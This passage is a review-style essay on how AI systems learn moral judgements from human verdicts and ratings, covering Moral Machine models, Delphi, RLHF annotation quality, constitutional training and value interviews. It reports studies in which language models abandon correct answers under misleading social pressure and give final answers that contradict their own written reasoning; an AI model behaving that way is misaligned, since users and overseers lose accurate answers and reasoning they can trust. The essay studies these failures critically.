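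The largest gap between the simple model and the data illustrates the problem. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% chose to spare the animals. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% result as noise, but with 649 answers it can't be ordinary sampling error, and a recording fault seems more likely. The network predicted 17% for that dilemma, so they didn't mistakenly add a principle that favours pets.

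The largest gaps between the simple model and the network led somewhere more useful. They involved a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. The simple model added its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing, and wrongly predicted that most people would let the human die. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, along with five other contrasts such as young and old. They repeated the process three times, and by the end the simple model was as accurate as the network:

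| Model | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| After adding the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting each dilemma's most common answer | 80.4% |

The last figure is an upper limit for any model that doesn't know who is answering, and it is somewhat too high because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, but the new features matter a great deal in the dilemmas they apply to.

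Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. In the first, people chose between saving a human and a dog, and saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other humans. In the second, people penalised a group more for crossing illegally if it contained an adult as well as a child, in three of the four comparisons where the researchers predicted this.

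The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. People treated women and athletes in the car's path as about halfway between legal and illegal crossers, but treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers suggest that people gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt because they wanted to save them.

A developer might well want to keep the second pattern, because children often don't understand that they are breaking a rule. The researchers' own explanation of the third pattern makes it look like a bias. The method found both patterns in the same way, and the experiments confirmed both. Agrawal and colleagues also add a preference for fit people over fat people to their model as a "deontological principle". This preference meets Cushman and colleagues' definition of a principle, but few people would defend it.

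The network shows researchers where a feature is missing, and they decide what that feature is. The network can find only combinations of its inputs, which are who is on each side, the signal and the car's position. If people spare some characters because the website's drawings of them are more appealing, the effect of the drawings will appear in both models as an effect of the characters themselves.

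### Rules from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that looks for rules instead of weights, using verdicts on which ethicists agree. An ethicist enters a choice between two actions, says which is better, names the relevant features and scores each action on them. In one example, a car can take over from its driver, and the features are preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people.

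Suppose the driver steers around an object into a clear lane. Leaving her in control scores 1 for autonomy and taking over scores −1, with no other difference. The ethicist prefers to leave her in control. In another case, the driver drifts in and out of her lane for no reason. Taking over is two points better for staying in lane and two points worse for autonomy, and the ethicist prefers taking over.

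The program starts with a rule that makes any action preferable to any other. It then tightens the rule until it no longer allows any verdict that the ethicist rejects, and adds an alternative clause whenever tightening would also exclude a verdict she accepts. After these two cases, the rule is that an action is preferable if it is at least one point better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than one point worse on either lane-keeping or autonomy. A developer can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, which helps when justifying what the system did.

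If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the logistic model gives each verdict a 50% chance, while GenEth reports a contradiction and the ethicist has to name a new feature or score the existing ones more finely. An ethicist who entered Switch and Footbridge with only the number of deaths would have to say what else distinguishes them. She could answer "means" or "force", and either would remove the contradiction, so GenEth can't determine which feature was missing.

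The method also assumes that both contradictory verdicts are right. Professional philosophers are as prone to order effects as other people, and an ethicist whose verdicts differed only because of the order of the cases would have to invent a distinction to justify them. The program also won't detect a confound that never produces a contradiction.

Anderson and Anderson prefer rules to weights, saying they had already proved that adding up weighted duties can't capture how duties interact. Their driving example doesn't illustrate this, because weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the five features, in the order above, reproduce the ethicist's verdict in all six cases. A model can also include weights for combinations of features, as Agrawal and colleagues' model did.

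A worse problem is that the rule learned from the six cases can contradict itself. One clause makes an action preferable whenever it is better for staying in lane, whatever else is at stake. If a driver leaves her lane to avoid a pedestrian, this clause ranks taking over and staying in lane above leaving her in control, while another clause ranks them the other way because leaving her in control prevents a collision. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule. Until then, a developer wouldn't know which untested situations it gets wrong.

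To evaluate the program, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas, including driving and search and rescue. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. However, about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

### Features proposed by a language model

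More recent work uses a language model to help choose the features. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 people to blame the agent, support the agent or stay neutral. Each person judged 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 verdicts.

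The COMETH system first sorts the scenarios about one kind of action into groups with similar verdicts and treats each group as a moral context. One context for euthanasia might contain the scenarios that most people support, and another those that divide opinion. A language model then reads the groups and lists descriptive features that distinguish them, such as explicit consent. It marks which features each scenario has, and a statistical model learns how strongly each feature indicates a context. To judge a new scenario, the system predicts its context from its features and gives that context's most common verdict.

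COMETH matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same language models for a verdict directly. The contrast is less impressive given that guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. One model often failed to answer in the required format, and the largest, which did follow it, matched the majority about 45% of the time without COMETH.

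The contexts may also be less distinct than they look. The system creates a new context when a scenario's verdicts differ from every existing context by more than 0.12 on a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Morlat and colleagues chose that threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 verdicts. With 17 verdicts, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would push about one scenario in eight over the threshold.

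Their example shows how a confound can arise. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% of respondents support him. The features recorded for this scenario include "Rural barn", "Late at night" and "Armed attacker", although the text doesn't mention a weapon. The language model seems to have added a fact that would excuse the shooting.

The researchers told the language model to avoid moral terms and to choose features that are common in one group and rare in the others. Any detail that happens to accompany supportive verdicts fits that description, whether or not it matters morally. A developer can at least read the list and delete a feature like "Late at night". She is less likely to notice that the model misapplied a sensible feature to one of 300 scenarios.

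### Looking for principles inside a network

Another approach is to train a network without constraining how it learns, then examine it afterwards. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on Moral Machine answers. Given the type and number of characters on each side of a dilemma, it predicted 77% of the answers correctly.

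To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how much each character changed its preference, allowing for the size of the groups. A pregnant woman made it 12 percentage points more likely to prefer a side, and a criminal made it 10 points less likely. An old woman lowered the chance by 6 points and a homeless person by 4. These numbers work much like feature weights, except that the researchers had to extract them from the network after training.

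They also looked for the parts of the network responsible. It distinguished criminals from other people mainly in the first of its two layers, and humans from animals mainly in the second. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers could remove a bias by altering the part where it is located, without rebalancing the data. They don't report trying this, and another of their results suggests it may be difficult. Disabling 45 neurons that seemed to carry the network's overall moral ranking reduced its agreement with that ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the ranking must also be stored elsewhere.

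Someone would also have to decide which preferences to remove. Goel and colleagues use "bias" for both the preference for humans over animals and the preference for executives and doctors over the homeless. Most developers would want to keep the first preference and remove the second, but nothing in the network's layers distinguishes them.

### Similarity instead of features

A learner can also judge a new case by its similarity to old ones, without a list of features. This still involves a choice of features, because something has to determine which cases count as similar.

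Suppose a learner has the totals for Switch (1.5) and Footbridge (0) from the invented example, and treats those two cases as unrelated. Gaussian process regression, a standard method, then predicts the trapdoor's total by multiplying each known total by that case's similarity to the trapdoor and adding the results. A learner that focuses on machinery might give the trapdoor a similarity of 0.9 to Switch and 0.1 to Footbridge, and so predict a total of 1.35, or 79% approval. A learner that focuses on the use of the victim might reverse the two similarities and predict 0.15, or 54%. Both predictions are based on the same verdicts and differ only because of the measure of similarity.

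*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a learner's errors on new cases grow as its sense of similarity diverges from people's. Misjudging how new cases resemble old ones increases these errors more than misjudging how the old ones resemble each other.

Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which a learner repeatedly chose from ten actions, drawn from a set of 50, and received a score based on people's moral ratings. The learners used various language models' estimates of how similar the actions were. Learners whose estimates were closer to human ones learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions and did better on actions they hadn't tried. The same was true for ten kinds of value judgement, including honesty and fairness.

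These results concern how well a learner reproduces people's judgements, including the parts that people would reject on reflection. If people group violent acts by how vivid they are, a learner with a human-like measure of similarity will do so too. It will extend their extra disapproval of one push to all other pushes, and it will have no weight for force that the developer could set to zero to correct this.

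## What do AI models trained on human judgements pick up?

A developer can set a feature's weight to zero only if someone has first chosen the features, and most current AI systems learn without such a list. Developers train a language model directly on verdicts or ratings, and it can take any situation a person can describe as input. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to question it much as psychologists question people.

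### Delphi

The best-known model trained on moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released as an online demo in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* describes how Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it. They started with a version of T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Given a description of a situation, Delphi classes it as good, bad or discretionary and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude".

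Jiang and colleagues see this as a large-scale version of the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. But Rawls wanted competent judges, whereas the Norm Bank relies on online crowdworkers, who are mostly white, educated Americans. He also wanted explicit principles, which Delphi doesn't provide.

The figure of 1.7 million also overstates the number of separate verdicts. Jiang and colleagues combined four existing data sets, then expanded them by attaching contexts to actions, turning statements into questions and reversing rules. For example, they could use the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings to generate another answer, that it isn't rude to do so.

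Delphi adjusts to context better than a list of forbidden acts would. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount.

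On held-out examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023. The comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on verdicts from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples. When the researchers gave examples to the older GPT-3, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8%. Much of Delphi's lead may therefore have come from learning how these annotators label situations.

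Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or fewer than 2,000. It could hardly have learned most of everyday morality from so few examples, so the underlying model must have picked up much of it from ordinary text. Some of Delphi's biases may also come from that text.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with 6% of those about economic groups, including poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", overall disagreement fell to 0.2%, so some of the original disagreements may have described how the world treats people rather than how it ought to.

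The researchers also trained a second version on corrected answers to 78,131 questions from the demo, most of them about gender, race or other identities. This reduced disagreement from 1.3% to 0.7%. The result is good evidence that human judgements can change a model's biases, but it doesn't establish that the Norm Bank caused the original biases.

Delphi's judgements about other cultures vary in accuracy. It classes a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it classes eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

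### Delphi's critics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, however accurate such a system becomes. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgements without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its developers intended. This is a fair criticism of Delphi's answers, but a system could avoid it by reporting "80% of annotators called this wrong", which only describes the annotators' judgements.

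Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral verdicts can't be checked this way, and the average may just be a common prejudice. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which a majority supports in some parts of Europe. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, but a model trained on today's verdicts doesn't take part in that process.

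Talat and colleagues also object to the data. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice rather than a moral verdict. The descriptions are also too short to include facts a careful judge would ask for. Finally, they worry that nobody is accountable for a new verdict that a model has put together from thousands of others, whereas a crowdworker can answer for her own. They would prefer developers to build in specific safety features, as carmakers do with seat belts, without trying to teach machines morality. This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant than to a car, because people will ask the assistant for advice on moral problems that its developers never considered.

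In their journal article, published after this critique, Jiang and colleagues concede that crowdworkers share prejudices and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend starting from verdicts by arguing that researchers who write rules impose more of their own values. They respond to the soy milk problem by citing moral psychology research that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. They also cite evidence that people's moral systems have much in common, and suggest correcting shared prejudices with explicit moral rules.

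This partly answers the complaint about prejudice, since the rules could exclude some popular but indefensible verdicts. But someone has to choose those rules, which brings back the researchers' own values. The article offers less on accountability, only the system's public release and a call for wider discussion.

### Does Delphi follow principles?

If Delphi can judge new situations, it must have generalised from the ones it was trained on. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out how by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Its answers put more weight on personal rights and freedoms than on community or religion. They also consistently favoured treating everyone's welfare as equally important and rejected harming one person for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that young, educated, liberal Americans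 tend to give similar answers, and that many of the annotators probably fit this description.

Delphi's verdicts on dilemmas fit these principles less well. Its output was "it's ok" for Switch and "it's not ok" for Footbridge. Both match most people's verdicts, but the Switch answer contradicts Delphi's blanket rejection of harm for the greater good. Delphi classed all eight of the other sacrifices the researchers tried as wrong. Its answers also seemed to follow the distinction between doing and allowing harm. It classed torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but classed declining to torture him as neutral.

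As with people, these two verdicts alone don't show that Delphi distinguishes means from side effects. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the more violent wording of "push him" may explain Delphi's answer to Footbridge.

Delphi was also inconsistent in ways that are hard to explain by any principle. It rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it follows tradition and the statement that such an action may be wrong. It classed 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, although people rated these as hardly wrong at all. Its judgements also did not always resemble those of its likely annotators. It classed as wrong all five acts that were disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dead dog. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to class these as acceptable, because people who think mainly in terms of rights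 usually do.

### Ratings as ground truth

Developers of commercial chatbots mostly rely on judgements of a model's answers, rather than of moral cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that

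P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The logistic function again converts scores into predicted preferences, using the difference between two answers' scores in place of a sum of feature weights. If 73% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A's score will be about one point higher.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this process treats every choice as a preference, even though some choices don't express one. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. In another group of 100, 46 prefer A and 54 have no opinion and choose at random. About 73 of this group will also choose A, so the reward model learns the same one-point difference. A developer trying to respect minority views would then be protecting a preference for B that nobody in the second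 group holds.

Survey researchers have known about such answers since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types:

| Type of rating | Where it comes from | Typical sign | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | Very different ratings of the same bland text | Exclude it or give it less weight |
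| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task, or the task is badly designed | Ratings that make no sense for the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | Ratings that stay stable and fit related views | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

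To tell them apart, developers can ask the same question on another day, reword it, reorder the options, or compare an annotator's answers to several questions about the same value. These checks won't catch annotators who interpret a word differently from each other but are each consistent. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both will look reliable.

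Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two existing data sets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends partly on content, since the researchers count an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the text gives no reason to have a preference.

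The other data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the researchers compared prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But there were only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentage could be very different for other prompts.

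Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because these annotators rated prompts as less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But people who rate almost everything near 100, the most harmful end of the scale, may have little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter would keep the harshest annotators rather than the most reliable ones. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

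These checks would reduce noise and some effects of wording. Like the rewording test, however, they would not detect a stable bias. A developer who relied on them alone would therefore treat a consistent reaction to personal force as a genuine preference.

### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional wording affects the verdicts of seven language models. They used 4,678 situations on which people disagree, from a web forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a sentence about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter began with "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". The models rated every version separately, from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely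 acceptable or praiseworthy).

The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. The claims in each group differ by a few words. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A reversal occurs when adding an emotion makes a group's unreasonable claims score higher on average than its reasonable ones.

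| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

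The changes in rating were measured on the forum situations, and the reversals on the claims about what people deserve. In both the Llama and Qwen families, emotional wording affected the larger model less on the forum situations. The effects on GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, both from 2025, were small, so emotional wording may matter little for the most capable models today, though this study alone is not enough to conclude that.

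The changes may not be mistakes. "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" suggests that the speaker regrets the purchase, although Saim and Jiang describe the emotions as unconnected to the act. Remorse raised the models' ratings on average, as it might raise a person's opinion of someone who recognises a fault. The study also differs from the experiments on disgust, which changed how the person judging felt rather than how the person in the story felt.

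Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorb links between emotion and blame from human writing. They didn't test this, and their own comparison with people fits the explanation poorly. Four annotators rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion added and 4.07 with a negative one, and only one of the four showed the pattern common among the models. Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond. They also rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have noticed the added words and tried to be consistent. Models could still have learned the link from how people write about wrongdoing, even if people don't use it when they judge.

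### Inaction and social pressure

Language models also seem to share people's preference for omissions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. One is omission bias, an excessive preference for doing nothing. Another is that rewording a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's decision.

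A model that tends to answer "no" will seem to prefer inaction when asked "Should she act?", so researchers also need to ask "Should she hold back?" If the model answers "no" to both, it is responding to the form of the question rather than to the difference between acting and failing to act.

A model can learn a bias from human judgements and still show it more strongly than people do. If 60% of people reject an act, a model that always gives the most likely answer will reject it every time. An amplified bias could also have a cause unrelated to human judgements, such as training a chatbot to be cautious. To tell which cause is responsible, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model with different training.

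In their own experiment, Kim and Flanigan tested whether social pressure changes models' answers. They gave nine models 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without giving a reason. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, all well behind the best current ones. Kim and Flanigan varied the instructions and the type, strength and direction of the pressure, and collected 972,000 responses in total.

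The main measure is the ratio

A = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure / share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

where a benchmark called ETHICS defines the right moral answers. A model that can tell good advice from bad should have an A above 1. For strong pressure, the average was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that in moral matters models give way to pressure whether or not it points in the right direction.

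This conclusion doesn't follow, because the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is no better than guessing. In both halves of the ratio, the pressure opposes the model's first answer. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the "right" ones match only by chance, and there is no reason to expect the model to defend them more firmly than the rest. A would therefore be near 1 even for a model with firm moral views of its own. The researchers repeated parts of the analysis with confident answers and with questions on which the models agreed, but those checks concern how often models give way to misleading pressure, so they don't remove the problem. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is also surprising on a benchmark of mostly clear-cut cases, and may mean that something went wrong when the questions were converted to a two-answer format.

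The experiment is better evidence that models can change their moral answers when merely told what other people think. Under strong misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, GPT-4o 13% and Llama-3.1-70B 10%. Telling models to reason step by step raised the average rate from 37% to 51%, while telling them to judge independently lowered it to 16%. Kim and Flanigan suggest that models defer to consensus on moral questions because they learned morality from aggregated human opinion. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it didn't vary how the models were trained. Not all deference is a bias, because a person who learns that most experts disagree with her has some reason to reconsider.

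### Right verdicts for the right reasons

One model can reject the plan in Footbridge because it uses a man as a means, and another because the text contains the word "push". Both would agree with most people, so a test that counts only matching verdicts can't distinguish them. Researchers assessing moral competence therefore also need to know why a model gives its verdicts. Haas and colleagues have proposed a roadmap for assessing moral competence in *Nature*.

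Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out what it learned from human judgements, because its stated reasons, like a person's, may not be the ones that determined its verdict. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which models reasoned step by step and then gave in to misleading pressure. In about 35% of the factual cases, the written reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer contradicted it. The same happened in 16% of the moral cases.

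Minimal pairs are a better test. This table gives the verdicts to expect from three models that all reject Footbridge, each because of a single feature:

| Change to Footbridge | Rejects harm as a means | Rejects personal force | Rejects the word "push" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a pole to force the man off the bridge | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The agent flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
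| The agent runs to a switch, and the collision pushes the man to his death | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Each model gives a different set of answers. Researchers would need several stories, because models were probably trained on discussions of trolley problems and may repeat familiar verdicts. They should also score each set of cases as a whole. In the groups of four claims that Saim and Jiang used, a model that approves of everything judges half the claims correctly but gets no group entirely right.

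Which set of answers is right depends on a moral premise about which features should matter. A model that judges for the right reasons may therefore agree with people less often than one that copies their judgements.

Minimal pairs show which features change a verdict, but not how the model computes it. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined one small model as it answered 54 moral questions, using a tool that lists the most active neurons and attaches an AI-written description to each. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third among all the listed neurons in the trolley questions, compared with ninth in the other questions. Some of the other highly ranked neurons had descriptions matching the setting or machinery of the story, so the researchers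 suggest that incidental vocabulary might influence the verdict. However, an active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Dasdan and colleagues leave it to future studies to change these neurons' activity and see whether the verdict changes.

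## Should an AI be trained on judgements, on principles or on the procedure behind them?

A developer might find that her model rejects the action in Footbridge because of the word "push". She could then collect better verdicts, write down a principle about using people as a means, or teach the model to work out what the people involved would agree to. Each option sets a different training target. To compare them, she needs to know what happens to confounds, how the target extends to new cases, who can inspect it and whose authority it rests on.

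### Copying verdicts

The simplest approach is to train the system to reproduce a large set of human verdicts, as was done with Delphi. The system then copies any confound that most annotators share, and it judges new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Reviewers can read the verdicts, but as Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, it is hard to tell which value a rating expresses. The ratings behind chatbots also have little public authority, because they come from a small group of paid contractors who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees. Data sets of moral verdicts mostly contain clear cases, such as pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground, so they offer little help with the ambiguous questions that people bring to a chatbot.

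Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, object that verdicts also reflect the limits of human attention. A person judging an act can consider more of those it affects or trace its consequences further, but she rarely has time to do both. A system that copies her verdicts will copy her shortcuts, even if it has enough computing power not to need them. Kanwal and colleagues would prefer a system's moral reasoning to expand with its resources. But they measure improvement against a fixed moral objective, and developers usually turn to verdicts because they lack such an objective.

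### Written constitutions

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer gives a language model a written list of principles. The model answers prompts, criticises its answers using the principles and rewrites them. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces further answers and compares them using the same list. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, in place of many of the human ratings used in RLHF.

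People can also write the principles directly instead of deriving them from measured judgements. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists five people and the company as authors. The writers of such a document can draw on moral psychology but don't have to. In 2023, Anthropic tried a collective version in which members of the public proposed statements and voted on each other's. Such votes measure which principles people accept, not which ones their judgements follow.

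Written principles keep out some confounds, because few people would propose a rule that killing with one's own muscles is worse than killing with a lever. Confounds can still affect how the model applies the principles, for instance if it detects a breach of "do not harm people" more readily in a vivid story than in a dry one. A list may also omit principles that people follow but can't state, unless a philosopher has already stated them.

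Anyone can read a constitution, but they may not be able to predict what a model will do with it. Klingefjord and colleagues and Razeghi both find such principles too vague to settle many cases. For example, one principle from the public exercise is that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities".

### Does a model absorb the outlook behind the words?

Vagueness would matter less if a model learned the general outlook of its constitution and applied it in new situations. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four constitutions: one consequentialist, one deontological, one that draws on Aristotle's account of virtue, and one that tells the model to serve human ends without choosing its own. The deontological constitution has separate articles on means and side effects and on doing and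 allowing harm. The researchers took these distinctions from moral philosophy rather than from experiments.

The researchers began with a version of Mistral-7B, a small model, that would help with almost anything. For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's replies to harmful requests. All four constitutions led to a refusal when the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The reason given was the harm to the team under the consequentialist constitution, and the co-worker's inviolable dignity under the deontological one.

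Each copy of the small model trained on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Some copies saw harmful requests on many topics, while others saw only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers then gave every copy 240 harmful requests. The starting model had given harmful answers 92.1% of the time. The figures for the trained copies were:

| Constitution | Trained on many topics | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
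|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Serving human ends | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The training greatly reduced harmful answers even on topics missing from the examples. The researchers removed anything about chemical or biological dangers from the harassment examples, yet copies trained on those examples gave harmful answers to only 32–44% of requests in that category, compared with 98% for the starting model. The ranking of the constitutions also depended on the training topics, with the virtue copy safest after training on many topics and the consequentialist copy safest after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well an outlook generalises, as well as how it performs on familiar requests.

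These figures don't show that the ethical outlooks caused the results. All four constitutions taught the copies to refuse harmful requests, and the study has no comparison copy that learned to refuse without a constitution.

In a further test with 360 statements about ethics, the consequentialist copies gave utilitarian answers on 75–84% of the relevant statements, up from 61% for the starting model. The deontological copies trained on a single topic gave deontological answers on 94–96% of the statements relevant to them, up from 63%. Del Pinal and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that later training brings out one of them.

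Other results fit less well. The deontological copy trained on many topics took the deontological side 63% of the time, no more often than the starting model, although its agreement with utilitarianism fell from 61% to 16%. The starting model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue, so the virtue copies had little room to improve. The copy trained on many topics to serve human ends became less likely to endorse deference, mainly because it hedged.

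The test also measured only which general statements a model endorses. The training answers use the vocabulary of each theory, so a copy could learn to talk like a deontologist without judging like one. A better test would use minimal pairs, which are cases that differ in a single feature. If the deontological copy has learned to apply the article on means, it should judge Evan, who uses a man's body to stop the boxcar, differently from Dennis, whose victim dies as a side effect, but it should judge the pole and trapdoor cases alike.

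### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted principles that come from the public but are more specific than the ones people vote for. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely practical. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but she values the intimacy it allows.

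The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Another is about a child who refuses to do his homework, and the third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider when it answers. If a participant gave a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good it was meant to protect or when the participant had faced a similar choice. It summarised each participant's answers on a card. One criterion from the interviews was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

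To rank the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who move from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers scored the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people consider A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements even if nobody compared D with B.

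Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was Informed Autonomy. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts, though one value on one topic is weak evidence.

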